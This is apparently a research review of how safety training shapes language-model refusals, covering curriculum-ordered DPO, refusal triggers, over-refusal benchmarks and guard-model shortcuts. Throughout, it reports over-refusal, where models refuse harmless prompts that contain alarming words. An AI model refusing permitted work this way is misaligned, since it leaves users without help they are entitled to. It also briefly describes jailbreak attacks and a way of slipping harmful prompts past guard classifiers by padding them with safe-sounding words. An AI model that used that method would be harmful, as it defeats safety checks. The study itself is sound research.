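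This method cut the time needed to match ordinary training by up to 70% and raised translation quality by up to 2.2 points on the standard BLEU scale. Platanios and colleagues also considered whether a model that sees only short sentences at first might develop a lasting bias toward short translations, a worry much like the one about keywords. They saw no sign of this, and their models later produced sentences of the right length. This is mildly encouraging, but every long sentence in the data contradicts a bias toward short ones, whereas only a minority of refusal examples may contradict a keyword rule.

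A growing pool changes how often the model sees each example as well as when. Suppose that the pool fills up exactly at the end of training and that $c_0$ is small enough to ignore. Let $q$ be an example's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Measuring time as a fraction of training, the example comes up

$$\int_{q^2}^{1} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1-q)$$

times as often as it would in shuffled training. The easiest examples appear twice as often, and the hardest almost never. If the pool is full halfway through, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 0.5 times as often. An improvement from this kind of sampling could therefore come from the order, from the extra practice on easy examples, or from both.

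### Curri-DPO, the forerunner

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, applied curriculum learning to DPO in a method called Curri-DPO. They took 5,000 prompts with four rated responses each and made three preference pairs per prompt. The preferred response was always the best of the four. The rejected response was the worst in the first stage, the third best in the second, and the second best in the last, so the choice became harder. The model trained in each stage became the reference model for the next.

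On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, the best version scored 7.43, compared with 6.91 for the same pairs shuffled together. Besides ordering the pairs, the best version changed the reference model during training. A staged version that kept the original reference model throughout scored only 6.94. The paper also reports mixed results from runs without separate stages, but it describes those runs as ordered in one place and randomly batched in another.

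A cleaner comparison used a 13-billion-parameter model and reversed the order of the training stages. The hard-first version did worse than the easy-first version on all four tests, which measure helpfulness. On MT-Bench, for example, it scored 6.98 and the easy-first version scored 7.05.

Pattnaik and colleagues tested Curri-DPO and ordinary DPO on prompts designed to get past refusal, and reported win rates of 69.0% and 59.4%. Ordinary DPO had trained on less data, however, because it used only one of the three pairs per prompt. The worry about keywords also concerns a period of training on blatant prompts alone, and Curri-DPO has no such period because it shows the model every prompt in every stage and changes only the responses.

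### How Kumar, Smith and Yadav set up their experiment

Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 preference pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o-mini check the labels. Many pairs were unsuitable for teaching safety. PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two responses, but in 82.2% of its pairs the safer response was still unsafe. HH-RLHF often marks a response as worse because it is less helpful, and 87.2% of its rejected responses were safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one left 10,931, or 11.8% of the total.

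The training started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with their built-in refusals removed. Every pair was scored separately for each model by the margin $m$ defined earlier, and high-margin pairs counted as easy.

The full method, Staged-Competence, splits the pairs into three buckets of increasing difficulty. The model trains on each bucket for as many updates as five full passes would take, drawing from a pool that starts with the bucket's easiest pairs and grows to include all of them. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next bucket. Kumar and colleagues chose three stages after trying one, three, five and seven on separate validation data.

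Replacing the reference model at the start of each stage renews a training signal that would otherwise fade. In DPO, a pair loses influence as the model comes to rank it correctly relative to the reference model. At the start of a new stage, the two models are identical, so the bracket in the DPO loss is zero and every pair has the same influence, half of the maximum. But replacing the reference also anchors the model to what it learned in the previous stage.

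The researchers compared the full method with ordinary shuffled DPO and three partial versions. The table gives the average harmful response rate over SORRY-Bench, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, three benchmarks not used in training. Every figure except those in the first row is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | How the pairs arrive | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Mean |
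|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 92.2% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed easy-first order | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, each shuffled; new reference each stage | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, each with a growing pool; new reference each stage | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

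### What the full method achieved

Staged-Competence had the lowest harmful response rate for every model on every benchmark. Across five attacks designed to bypass refusal, it lowered the average success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which reports reductions of 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points. An earlier abstract by Kumar and colleagues gave larger reductions, of 16% and 20%.

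The gap between the methods is much smaller on familiar data. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, all five methods ranked the safe response first at rates within roughly three percentage points of one another for each model. Yet the trained models behaved very differently on new prompts. We would expect this if they had learned different rules, but it doesn't show what those rules are.

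Kumar and colleagues tested whether the improvement extended to kinds of harm that were rare in training. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On those prompts, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common categories. The rate fell by about three quarters in both groups, though the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories. The method therefore did more than teach the model to refuse the most familiar topics. For example, requests about malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and the harmful response rate for them fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

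The method did less well in some categories. Among those that drew any harmful answers, the rate of such answers fell proportionally least for prompts labeled "other / not clearly harmful", from 51.8% to 32.1%. It also stayed fairly high for unqualified professional advice (18.7%) and political campaigning (15.0%). People can make such requests in ordinary words, so a model that still refused by keyword would produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise because these requests are hard to judge, so that even a model that understood them perfectly might disagree with the benchmark about whether to refuse.

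Several further checks support the overall result. Two of the authors labeled 200 responses by hand without seeing which method had produced them. The automated judge agreed with them 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses it had labeled safe. On a larger and noisier set of 45,175 pairs, the full method cut the average harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen3-8B, though only from 72.2% to 65.6% for LLaMA-3-8B. In single runs on Qwen3 models of three sizes, its advantage over shuffled DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

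On the benchmarks tested, the benefit was much smaller for models that still had their original safety training. Standard DPO already brought their harmful response rates to between zero and 6.7%, and the method's largest further improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, for LLaMA-3-8B on SORRY-Bench. In the main experiment, the method also modestly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

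### What order contributed by itself

The Sequential version is the most useful for judging the effect of order. It has one stage, one fixed reference model and the same pairs as shuffled DPO, but presents them from easy to hard. Its harmful response rate was lower than shuffled DPO's on all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For LLaMA-3-8B on SORRY-Bench, for example, the rate fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. It also did better against both attacks for which the paper compares all five methods.

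Easy-first training's nine wins out of nine are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three benchmarks test the same trained models. If order made no difference, easy-first training would come out ahead on all three models by chance one time in eight. The size of the gaps is better evidence. For LLaMA and Yi, the gaps are roughly two to eight times the standard deviation across shuffled runs. For Qwen, they are 4.4, 4.7 and 1.9 points, with standard deviations of 6.1, 10.3 and 5.3, so the Qwen results could easily be noise.

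On average, order alone lowered the harmful response rate by 4.2 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method. Sqrt-Competence, which adds a growing pool without separate stages, lowered it by almost 10 points. But that version probably also gives the model more practice on easy pairs, for the reason given above. Kumar and colleagues did not run two controls that would help separate the effect of order from that of extra practice. One is a shuffled run that shows each pair as often as the growing pool does, and the other is Wu and colleagues' pool that grows in random order.

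Even the Sequential version is a fairly weak test of entrenchment. Training makes five passes through the data, and if each pass repeats the fixed order, the model returns to the easy pairs four times after first seeing the hard ones. The Curri-DPO version separates the stages more sharply, because the model finishes all its training on the easiest third before moving on. Like the Sequential version, it gave fewer harmful answers than shuffled DPO on all nine combinations, though it did slightly worse against one attack on Qwen (34.3% compared with 31.6%).

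The experiment had no hard-first version, so we can't tell whether starting with easy pairs helped. Sorting in either direction could help, for instance by grouping similar pairs together. Saglietti and colleagues found settings in which easy-first and hard-first order both beat shuffling.

### Why fewer harmful answers could still mean refusal by keyword

The harmful response rate is measured only on harmful prompts, so a model can lower it by refusing in response to more words. For example, if a model refuses every prompt that contains a word from a certain list, and the list covers 75 of a benchmark's 100 harmful prompts, its harmful response rate is 25%. If further training lengthens the list to cover 90, the rate drops to 10%. That is close to the improvement that Kumar and colleagues measured, but this model is no better at recognizing intent and is more likely to refuse the question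 about killing a Python process.

A model that refuses by keyword could also score well on these benchmarks. The paper prints two AdvBench prompts that shuffled DPO answered and Staged-Competence refused. One asks for a script to "spread malware" and the other for a plan to "steal sensitive information", so the harm is explicit in the wording of both. Kumar and colleagues show that a simple classifier can easily tell the benchmark prompts from the training prompts. This confirms that the test prompts are unfamiliar, but unfamiliar prompts can still contain the same alarming words as the training prompts.

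PAIR is the most relevant of the attacks because it rewords the request, and a keyword rule should handle rewording worst. On LLaMA-3-8B, Staged-Competence and shuffled DPO were within one standard deviation of each other on this attack, the smallest gain for any model and attack. The test used only 40 harmful behaviors, so the result is only a hint.

The training data also don't discourage a broad rule, because every rejected response is unsafe and so no pair teaches the model that a refusal was the wrong choice. The only direct check is over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. Kumar and colleagues' full method refused 0.3% of these prompts on LLaMA, none on Qwen and 1.1% on Yi, compared with 0.1%, none and 1.6% for shuffled DPO. A model that refused every prompt containing "kill" would have done far worse, so the full method did not produce a keyword rule that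 crude.

The paper reports over-refusal only for shuffled DPO and the full method, so there is no figure for the version that changes only the order. Both reported rates are near zero, which leaves the test little room to show a difference. A model that reacted to longer phrases typical of harmful requests could also pass it. The over-refusal rate covers only harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure whether a model answers plainly worded harmful requests, such as the one about the relative and her house.

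The bigger obstacle is that "easy" may not have meant blatantly harmful. Before training, these models answered between 73% and 94% of the harmful prompts on each benchmark, so the easy prompts, which they already handled safely, may have been mild or ambiguous, and many blatant prompts may have ended up in the hard bucket. If so, the curriculum ran partly from subtle to blatant wording, the reverse of the order that is supposed to cause refusal by keyword. Kumar and colleagues have released their data and code, so counting the alarming words in each bucket would take little work.

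The training method may also have protected the models. Kumar and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, in this case in only part of each layer. An easy stage therefore could not erode the features stored in the original weights, which is one way early training might do lasting harm. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether the advantage holds when training can change the whole network.

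## The case that the content of the data matters more than its order

Some researchers argue that a model refuses by keyword because nothing in its training data contradicts the keyword rule, so the rule forms whichever examples come first. Contrast pairs, which are prompts that share keywords but have opposite labels, do contradict it. On this view, the rule should fade once the model has seen enough of these pairs, whether they come early or late in training.

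The table illustrates this prediction with the lowest point of the two-weight model's regularized loss as the share of conflicting prompts grows, using the same penalty as before.

| Conflicting prompts | Keyword weight $a$ | Intent weight $b$ | Right response to a conflicting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.87 | 0.93 | 6% |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.89 | 36% |
| 5% | 0.73 | 2.67 | 77% |
| 25% | 0.27 | 3.24 | 94% |
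| 50% | 0 | 3.36 | 97% |

The first few exceptions have most of the effect. Language models might not behave this way, so experiments on real refusal training are needed to test this view.

### What counts as a refusal trigger

The most detailed experiments come from Xue and colleagues. They define a refusal trigger as what is left of a harmful training prompt after removing the signs of harmful intent. To extract triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each prompt and then rewrite the prompt, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. The harmless request about getting documents out of a filing cabinet, for example, started as a prompt about breaking in to steal them. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version, and repeated the extraction if it wouldn't.

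Even a phrase as innocent as "Can you help me" can become a trigger for refusal, so hard examples placed at the end of a curriculum could extend the keyword shortcut instead of correcting it. A subtle harmful prompt contradicts the rule that only alarming words call for refusal, but its own wording can become a trigger too. If a model trains on the prompt about the relative and her house without any harmless prompts that resemble it, the model may learn to refuse questions about signing documents.

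In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a trigger of this kind in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The data contained several refusals to give technical details about the iPhone 13, and the trained model refused a range of harmless questions about the phone.

### Do trained models refuse the triggers?

Xue and colleagues tested trained models on the triggers themselves and on three rewordings of each. The closest rewording keeps every entity, event and action, the middle one may drop one of them, and the loosest may drop any number. These are the refusal rates for Llama3-U, a version of Llama 3 8B without its built-in refusals, before and after SFT:

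| Test prompt | Before training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Closest rewording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Middle rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosest rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The refusals-only column is weak evidence for triggers. A model that never sees an answered prompt can reach the lowest loss by refusing everything, and the paper gives no refusal rate for unrelated harmless prompts after the same training. The last column is more informative because refusing everything would not have minimized the loss there. In that column, the model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training prompts.

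The researchers also compared the internal states of a Llama 2 model trained on refusals only. They took harmless requests from Koala, a collection of general chat prompts, and measured the cosine similarity between the model's state at the last token of each request and its state at the last token of each trigger, averaged from the 15th layer onward. The requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs, whether the researchers used the nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20.

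This fits the trigger account, but it would also happen simply because this model refuses nearly all the triggers. At the last token, the model is about to start its response, so two prompts could have similar states there because both are about to be refused, even if they have nothing else in common. Measuring the similarity before refusal training would have avoided this problem.

### Matched and generic harmless data

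If triggers cause over-refusal, the natural remedy is to train the model to answer them. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 harmless examples built from the triggers with training on about 22,000 from Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions. They used the same harmful examples in both cases. The table gives the results for Llama3-U.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched data |
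|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal of harmless prompts** | | | |
| Koala | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| JBench-B (harmless counterparts of harmful requests) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench-H (hard over-refusal prompts) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Harmful response rate** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
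| JBench-H | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched data made the model far more usable but led to a few more harmful answers. The increase in harmful answers was larger in a reinforcement-learning version of the experiment, which rewarded the model according to a rule-based check of its responses. There, matched data cut refusals on JBench-B from 67% to 18% but raised the harmful response rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.22% to 25.33%.

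The two harmless sets differ in size as well as content, and no run used 248 random Alpaca examples. A further test partly makes up for this. When the researchers built the harmless set from the middle or loosest rewordings of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% or 60.34%, respectively, about as bad as with Alpaca. So the close match between the rewordings and the triggers seems to be what helped.

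The arithmetic result is the hardest to explain with triggers. After training with Alpaca, the model refused arithmetic problems more often than it refused the triggers, though a problem about counting apples has little in common with a request for help with theft. One possible explanation is that the model learned to recognize Alpaca. If all the harmless examples come from one source and all the harmful ones from another, "refuse unless the prompt looks like Alpaca" fits the data perfectly. Matched examples prevent this shortcut because they share their topics and style with the harmful prompts, which leaves harm as the main difference. If this explanation is right, the result supports the view that content matters, but the shortcut doesn't depend on words linked to harm.

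The improvement was smaller on the harmless prompts that most resemble harmful ones, which are the best test of refusal by keyword. Llama3-U still refused more than half of them. On JBench-B, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-U, another model without built-in refusals, only fell from 90% to 75%. The paper says refusal fell below the baseline, but in its figures Llama3-U refused more often than the untrained model on every benchmark.

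Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They therefore counted an evasive reply without such a phrase as an answer, and as a harmful answer if the prompt was harmful, even if the reply contained nothing useful. This miscounting could not produce a 95-point gap on arithmetic, but it could account for some of the small differences in harmful response rate. They also never varied the order of the examples, so their results show that content can have a large effect on over-refusal, but not that its effect is larger than that of order.

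### Changing one ingredient at a time

Murray and colleagues ran a cleaner test of content, on a habit other than safety refusals. One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, and about 250 of these correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

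The researchers trained new models with varying numbers of these corrections and of true claims phrased the same way. Removing corrections and adding true claims each reduced the wrong denials, and in every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is what the content view predicts for contrast pairs, that the shortcut weakens while the intended behavior stays.

Other habits that Tülu 3 learned in SFT persisted through DPO and reinforcement learning, though they sometimes became weaker or stronger. Murray and colleagues tracked some of these habits across model sizes and found them at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

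The content of the responses matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* used the same 256 harmful prompts throughout and changed only the training responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when each training response had a stock refusal sentence followed by a reason, and 71% when the responses gave only the reason. Removing the refusal sentence left the model's harmful response rate at 2% on one benchmark and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

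In a second experiment, about 51 of the 256 responses contained the stock sentence, all of them responses to harmful prompts that included one chosen word. The table shows how often the models then answered harmless prompts containing that word.

| Chosen word | No stock sentence | Stock sentence with this word only |
|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 52% |
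| shoot | 88% | 72% |

This comes close to creating a keyword shortcut on purpose, but the effects are modest. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so the drop for "kill" is a difference of three prompts. Most of the drop for "money" is not due to that word, because answers to those prompts fell to 42% whichever other word the researchers chose.

Models don't always learn the shortcuts present in their training data. For *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained 162 models on mathematics, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. A misleading pattern affected 10% or 90% of the training examples. The higher share often lowered accuracy, but sometimes accuracy held steady or rose slightly. None of these tasks involved refusal, so the study is only a general reason not to assume that a dataset's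 makeup determines what a model learns.

### Over-refusal without any refusals to imitate

According to the trigger account, models learn to refuse in response to harmless cues because training pairs those cues with refusals. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, trained models without any such pairs, and the models still over-refused.

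Their data consisted of 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and up to 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a *harmful* response. The model imitated the ordinary answers, and a penalty pushed it away from the harmful ones:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\Big\lVert \hat e(y_{i,t}) - \sum_{w} Q_\theta(w \mid p_i, y_{i,<t})\,\hat e(w)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $p_i$ is a harmful prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of its harmful response, $Q_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives each next token $w$, and the vector $\hat e(w)$ represents the meaning of $w$. The loss therefore falls as the average meaning of the model's predictions moves away from that of the harmful token, so switching to a synonym lowers the loss only slightly. The expression comes from a lower bound on the earth mover distance, which measures how much probability must be moved,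 and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

Llama 7B trained with penalties on only 100 harmful examples gave 5 harmful responses to 518 harmful prompts, compared with 80 when it was trained on 100 safe responses instead. But as the models became safer, they also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Lu and colleagues plotted over-refusal against safety and found that both kinds of model fell along the same curve. They concluded that refusals in the training data are not the cause of over-refusal.

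This refutes a strict version of the trigger account, in which a model needs refusals to imitate, but it does less damage to the underlying idea. The harmful prompts still contained their triggers, and the penalty still taught the model not to comply with prompts like these. A model that can't comply has to write something else, and it has probably seen many refusals in its pretraining text. The original data also contained nothing designed to show that the same cues can be harmless. On balance, the study looks more like a second way to produce the same fault than like evidence against triggers. Nobody has checked this directly, but it would be easy to extract triggers from the 1,000 prompts and see whether the penalized models refuse them.

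The single curve is harder to reconcile with *Refuse without Refusal*, where dropping the refusal sentence greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety. A likely difference is that those models learned from explanations of what is wrong with a request, which a penalty on harmful responses doesn't provide. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the explanations named the requested action, and 66% when they were generic.

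### Why contrast examples sometimes fail

A later paper with the same first author offers a cause that would cover both routes. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, start from a standard approximation for how training on a prompt $x$ changes the probability of a response $y$ to another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similar the two prompts are in their effect on the model's parameters. Using 25 prompts of each kind, they found that $K$ was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary SFT barely changed it. Whatever the model learns about the harmful prompts will then spill over to the look-alikes, whether it learns to imitate a refusal or to avoid a harmful answer. Part of the problem therefore predates refusal training, and no choice of refusal data starts from a clean slate.

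The same paper tested the simplest remedy, which is to mix in look-alikes with helpful answers. The researchers added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Even on those same 250 prompts, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose only from 66% to 74%, and for Llama-3-8B it rose from 79% to 84%. On OR-Bench, which was not in the training data, the share went from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B, and slipped from 72% to 69% for a smaller Qwen model. (The paper's own method uses contrasting prompts *before* refusal training, which makes order matter again.)

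The results were even worse in the 2024 study. Lu and colleagues suspected that their models were refusing based on individual words, so they added 3,335 harmless prompts built around alarming words from the harmful ones. The models became less safe, and when the researchers raised the penalty to compensate, the models began answering in languages other than English. The researchers blame the machine-written data.

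The balance of the data may also be at fault. With five new harmless prompts for each alarming word, the word could have become a sign that a prompt was harmless. Training the two-weight model on such a mix would make its keyword weight negative. The paper doesn't report over-refusal for these models, so it's unclear whether the contrast examples weakened their tendency to refuse by keyword.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain how a model can keep refusing look-alikes even when the training data label them correctly. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus the log-probability of answering it. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful prompts, with average gradient $\bar g$, the change is

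$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\ \bar g\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients that would come from training the model to refuse or to answer the look-alike. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful prompts' gradients resembled $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{answer}}$. They also resembled one another, so their effects add up, while the look-alikes' gradients point in more varied directions.

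Each harmful example thus undoes some of what the contrast examples teach. That would help explain why 248 matched examples, about one per harmful prompt, helped so much for Xue and colleagues, while 250 look-alikes against 1,000 refusals helped so little in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. But if refusals counteract contrast examples, order may still matter, because a long run of refusals at the end of training could gradually undo what the contrast examples had taught.

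## Do trained models refuse on words or on intent?

All three views about order assume that safety-trained models refuse on words. The evidence that models refuse harmless requests with alarming words is strong but partly out of date. Many chat models of 2023 and 2024 did so, and small models in training experiments still do, but the leading models of late 2026 rarely do in their developers' tests. The failures on harmful requests in plain words are large and recent, but a keyword rule is only one of several possible causes.

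### Harmless requests with alarming words

XSTest's harmless prompts come in ten types of 25 each. They include words with two meanings, figures of speech such as killing time, violent acts in video games, definitions, historical events, and private details of fictional characters. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues gave three models these prompts and their harmful counterparts, and labeled the replies by hand. They ran two of the models with and without a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The table counts only outright refusals, and the last column is the difference between the two rates.

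| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful counterparts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 |

A model that relied only on the word a pair shares, such as "kill", would refuse both prompts equally often, so the gap would be zero. None of these models relied only on the shared word, even in 2023. But the gap may overstate how well they understood the requests, because the two prompts in a pair differ by a few words. A model could tell killing a person from killing a Python process by checking whether "kill" appears near "person", without understanding what the user wants.

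Some of the refusals look more like excess caution than misreading. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 prompts that place a violent act in a safe context. Röttger and colleagues observe that it mostly recognized the context. For example, when asked about killing someone in a video game, it declined to help "whether in a video game or in real life". GPT-4's refusals were concentrated in prompts about private details of fictional characters, where it refused 13 of 25. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may want the model to be very sensitive about privacy, even if that leads to some silly refusals. A model that refuses too broadly on a topic can get the same score on harmless prompts as one that refuses on particular words.

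The test soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of the harmless prompts, and it introduces a larger and harder set. The researchers had a language model with few safety restrictions write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then turn each request into five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. They kept the roughly 80,000 prompts that passed a safety vote by three other models. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several of the newest or largest models refused. Another 600 harmful prompts are included to identify models that answer everything.

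On the full set, an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Later models generally refused fewer. Across 32 models, the ranking by refusal of harmful prompts closely matched the ranking by refusal of the hard harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). This pattern could arise if the models used keyword rules of different strictness, or if they judged intent imperfectly and differed in how cautious they were, so the correlation can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

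Some prompts in the hard subset may also be wrongly labeled as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, which they consider an upper limit, 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Since the hard subset contains only prompts that several models refused, it may have a higher proportion of mislabeled prompts than the full set, and models would be right to refuse those.

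### How current models do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two tests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, one using harmful requests and the other using harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table gives results for the bare model, as developers reach it through the API, and for the model with the claude.ai system prompt. Neither setup includes the separate filters that Anthropic adds in its products. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and has since released version 5.2.

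| Model | Refused harmless, API | Refused harmless, claude.ai | Harmful response rate, API | Harmful response rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |

A model that refused whenever an alarming word appeared could hardly have refusal rates this low on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But Anthropic chose these requests for their subject matter, not for wording that resembles harmful requests, so this test is probably easier than OR-Bench's hard subset.

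The harmful answers don't look like keyword errors either. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to recognize and refuse the explicit request, but then made the mistake of adding related practical details in the name of reducing harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra refused harmless requests less often than its predecessors and handled harmful ones more safely. Making a model more or less cautious would improve one of these and worsen the other, so Astra must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

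The improvement is uneven. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Filters around a model also cause some over-refusal. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will still block some harmless uses. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the blocks on biology questions to Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

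The experiments with stock refusals showed that it is still easy to make smaller models refuse by keyword. It is therefore still worth asking whether training on easy examples first contributes to the problem, even if the largest developers' released models now rarely refuse harmless prompts because of keywords. Those developers use far more data and several stages of training, any of which might have removed a keyword rule the model learned earlier.

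### Guard models and the distribution of words

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Some guard models have public training data, which makes it possible to check the words a model relies on against the words it saw. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, did this for WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each word $w$ goes with a label $y$ (safe or harmful) in the training data:

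$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The score is high for words that are common and unevenly split between safe and harmful prompts. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words such as "Write", "Generate" and "Create" went with harmful prompts. None of these terms relates to danger. WildGuard's training data include many machine-written examples, in which the safe prompts are typically questions and the harmful ones are commands.

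To test whether the guard models had learned this, the researchers made meaningless lists of words typical of harmful prompts. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged these lists more often than lists of random words, and flagged more of them as they grew longer. When the researchers added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones, NemoGuard missed up to 135 and WildGuard up to 20.

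They then compared WildGuard's performance on six test sets with the share of each kind of word in the harmless prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful prompts the guard model flags.

| Test set | Words typical of safe training prompts | Words typical of harmful training prompts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
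| WildGuard's own test set | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 72.4% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 56.9% |

In the safe training prompts, the two shares were 33.0% and 16.5%. WildGuard performs best on XSTest, whose shares are closest to these. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard model loses accuracy when the distribution of keywords shifts.

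Two results in the table cast doubt on the keyword account. The harmless prompts in WildGuard's own test set and OR-Bench have nearly the same mix of words, yet precision is 92.6% on WildGuard's test set and 39.9% on OR-Bench, a difference that keywords of this kind can't explain. (OR-Bench consists of prompts written to draw refusals, so a low score there is partly by design, and precision also depends on how many of a test's prompts are harmful.) WildGuard also caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, even though 36.2% of their words are typical of safe training prompts and only 13.5% are typical of harmful ones. It seems to use the words as one cue among several.

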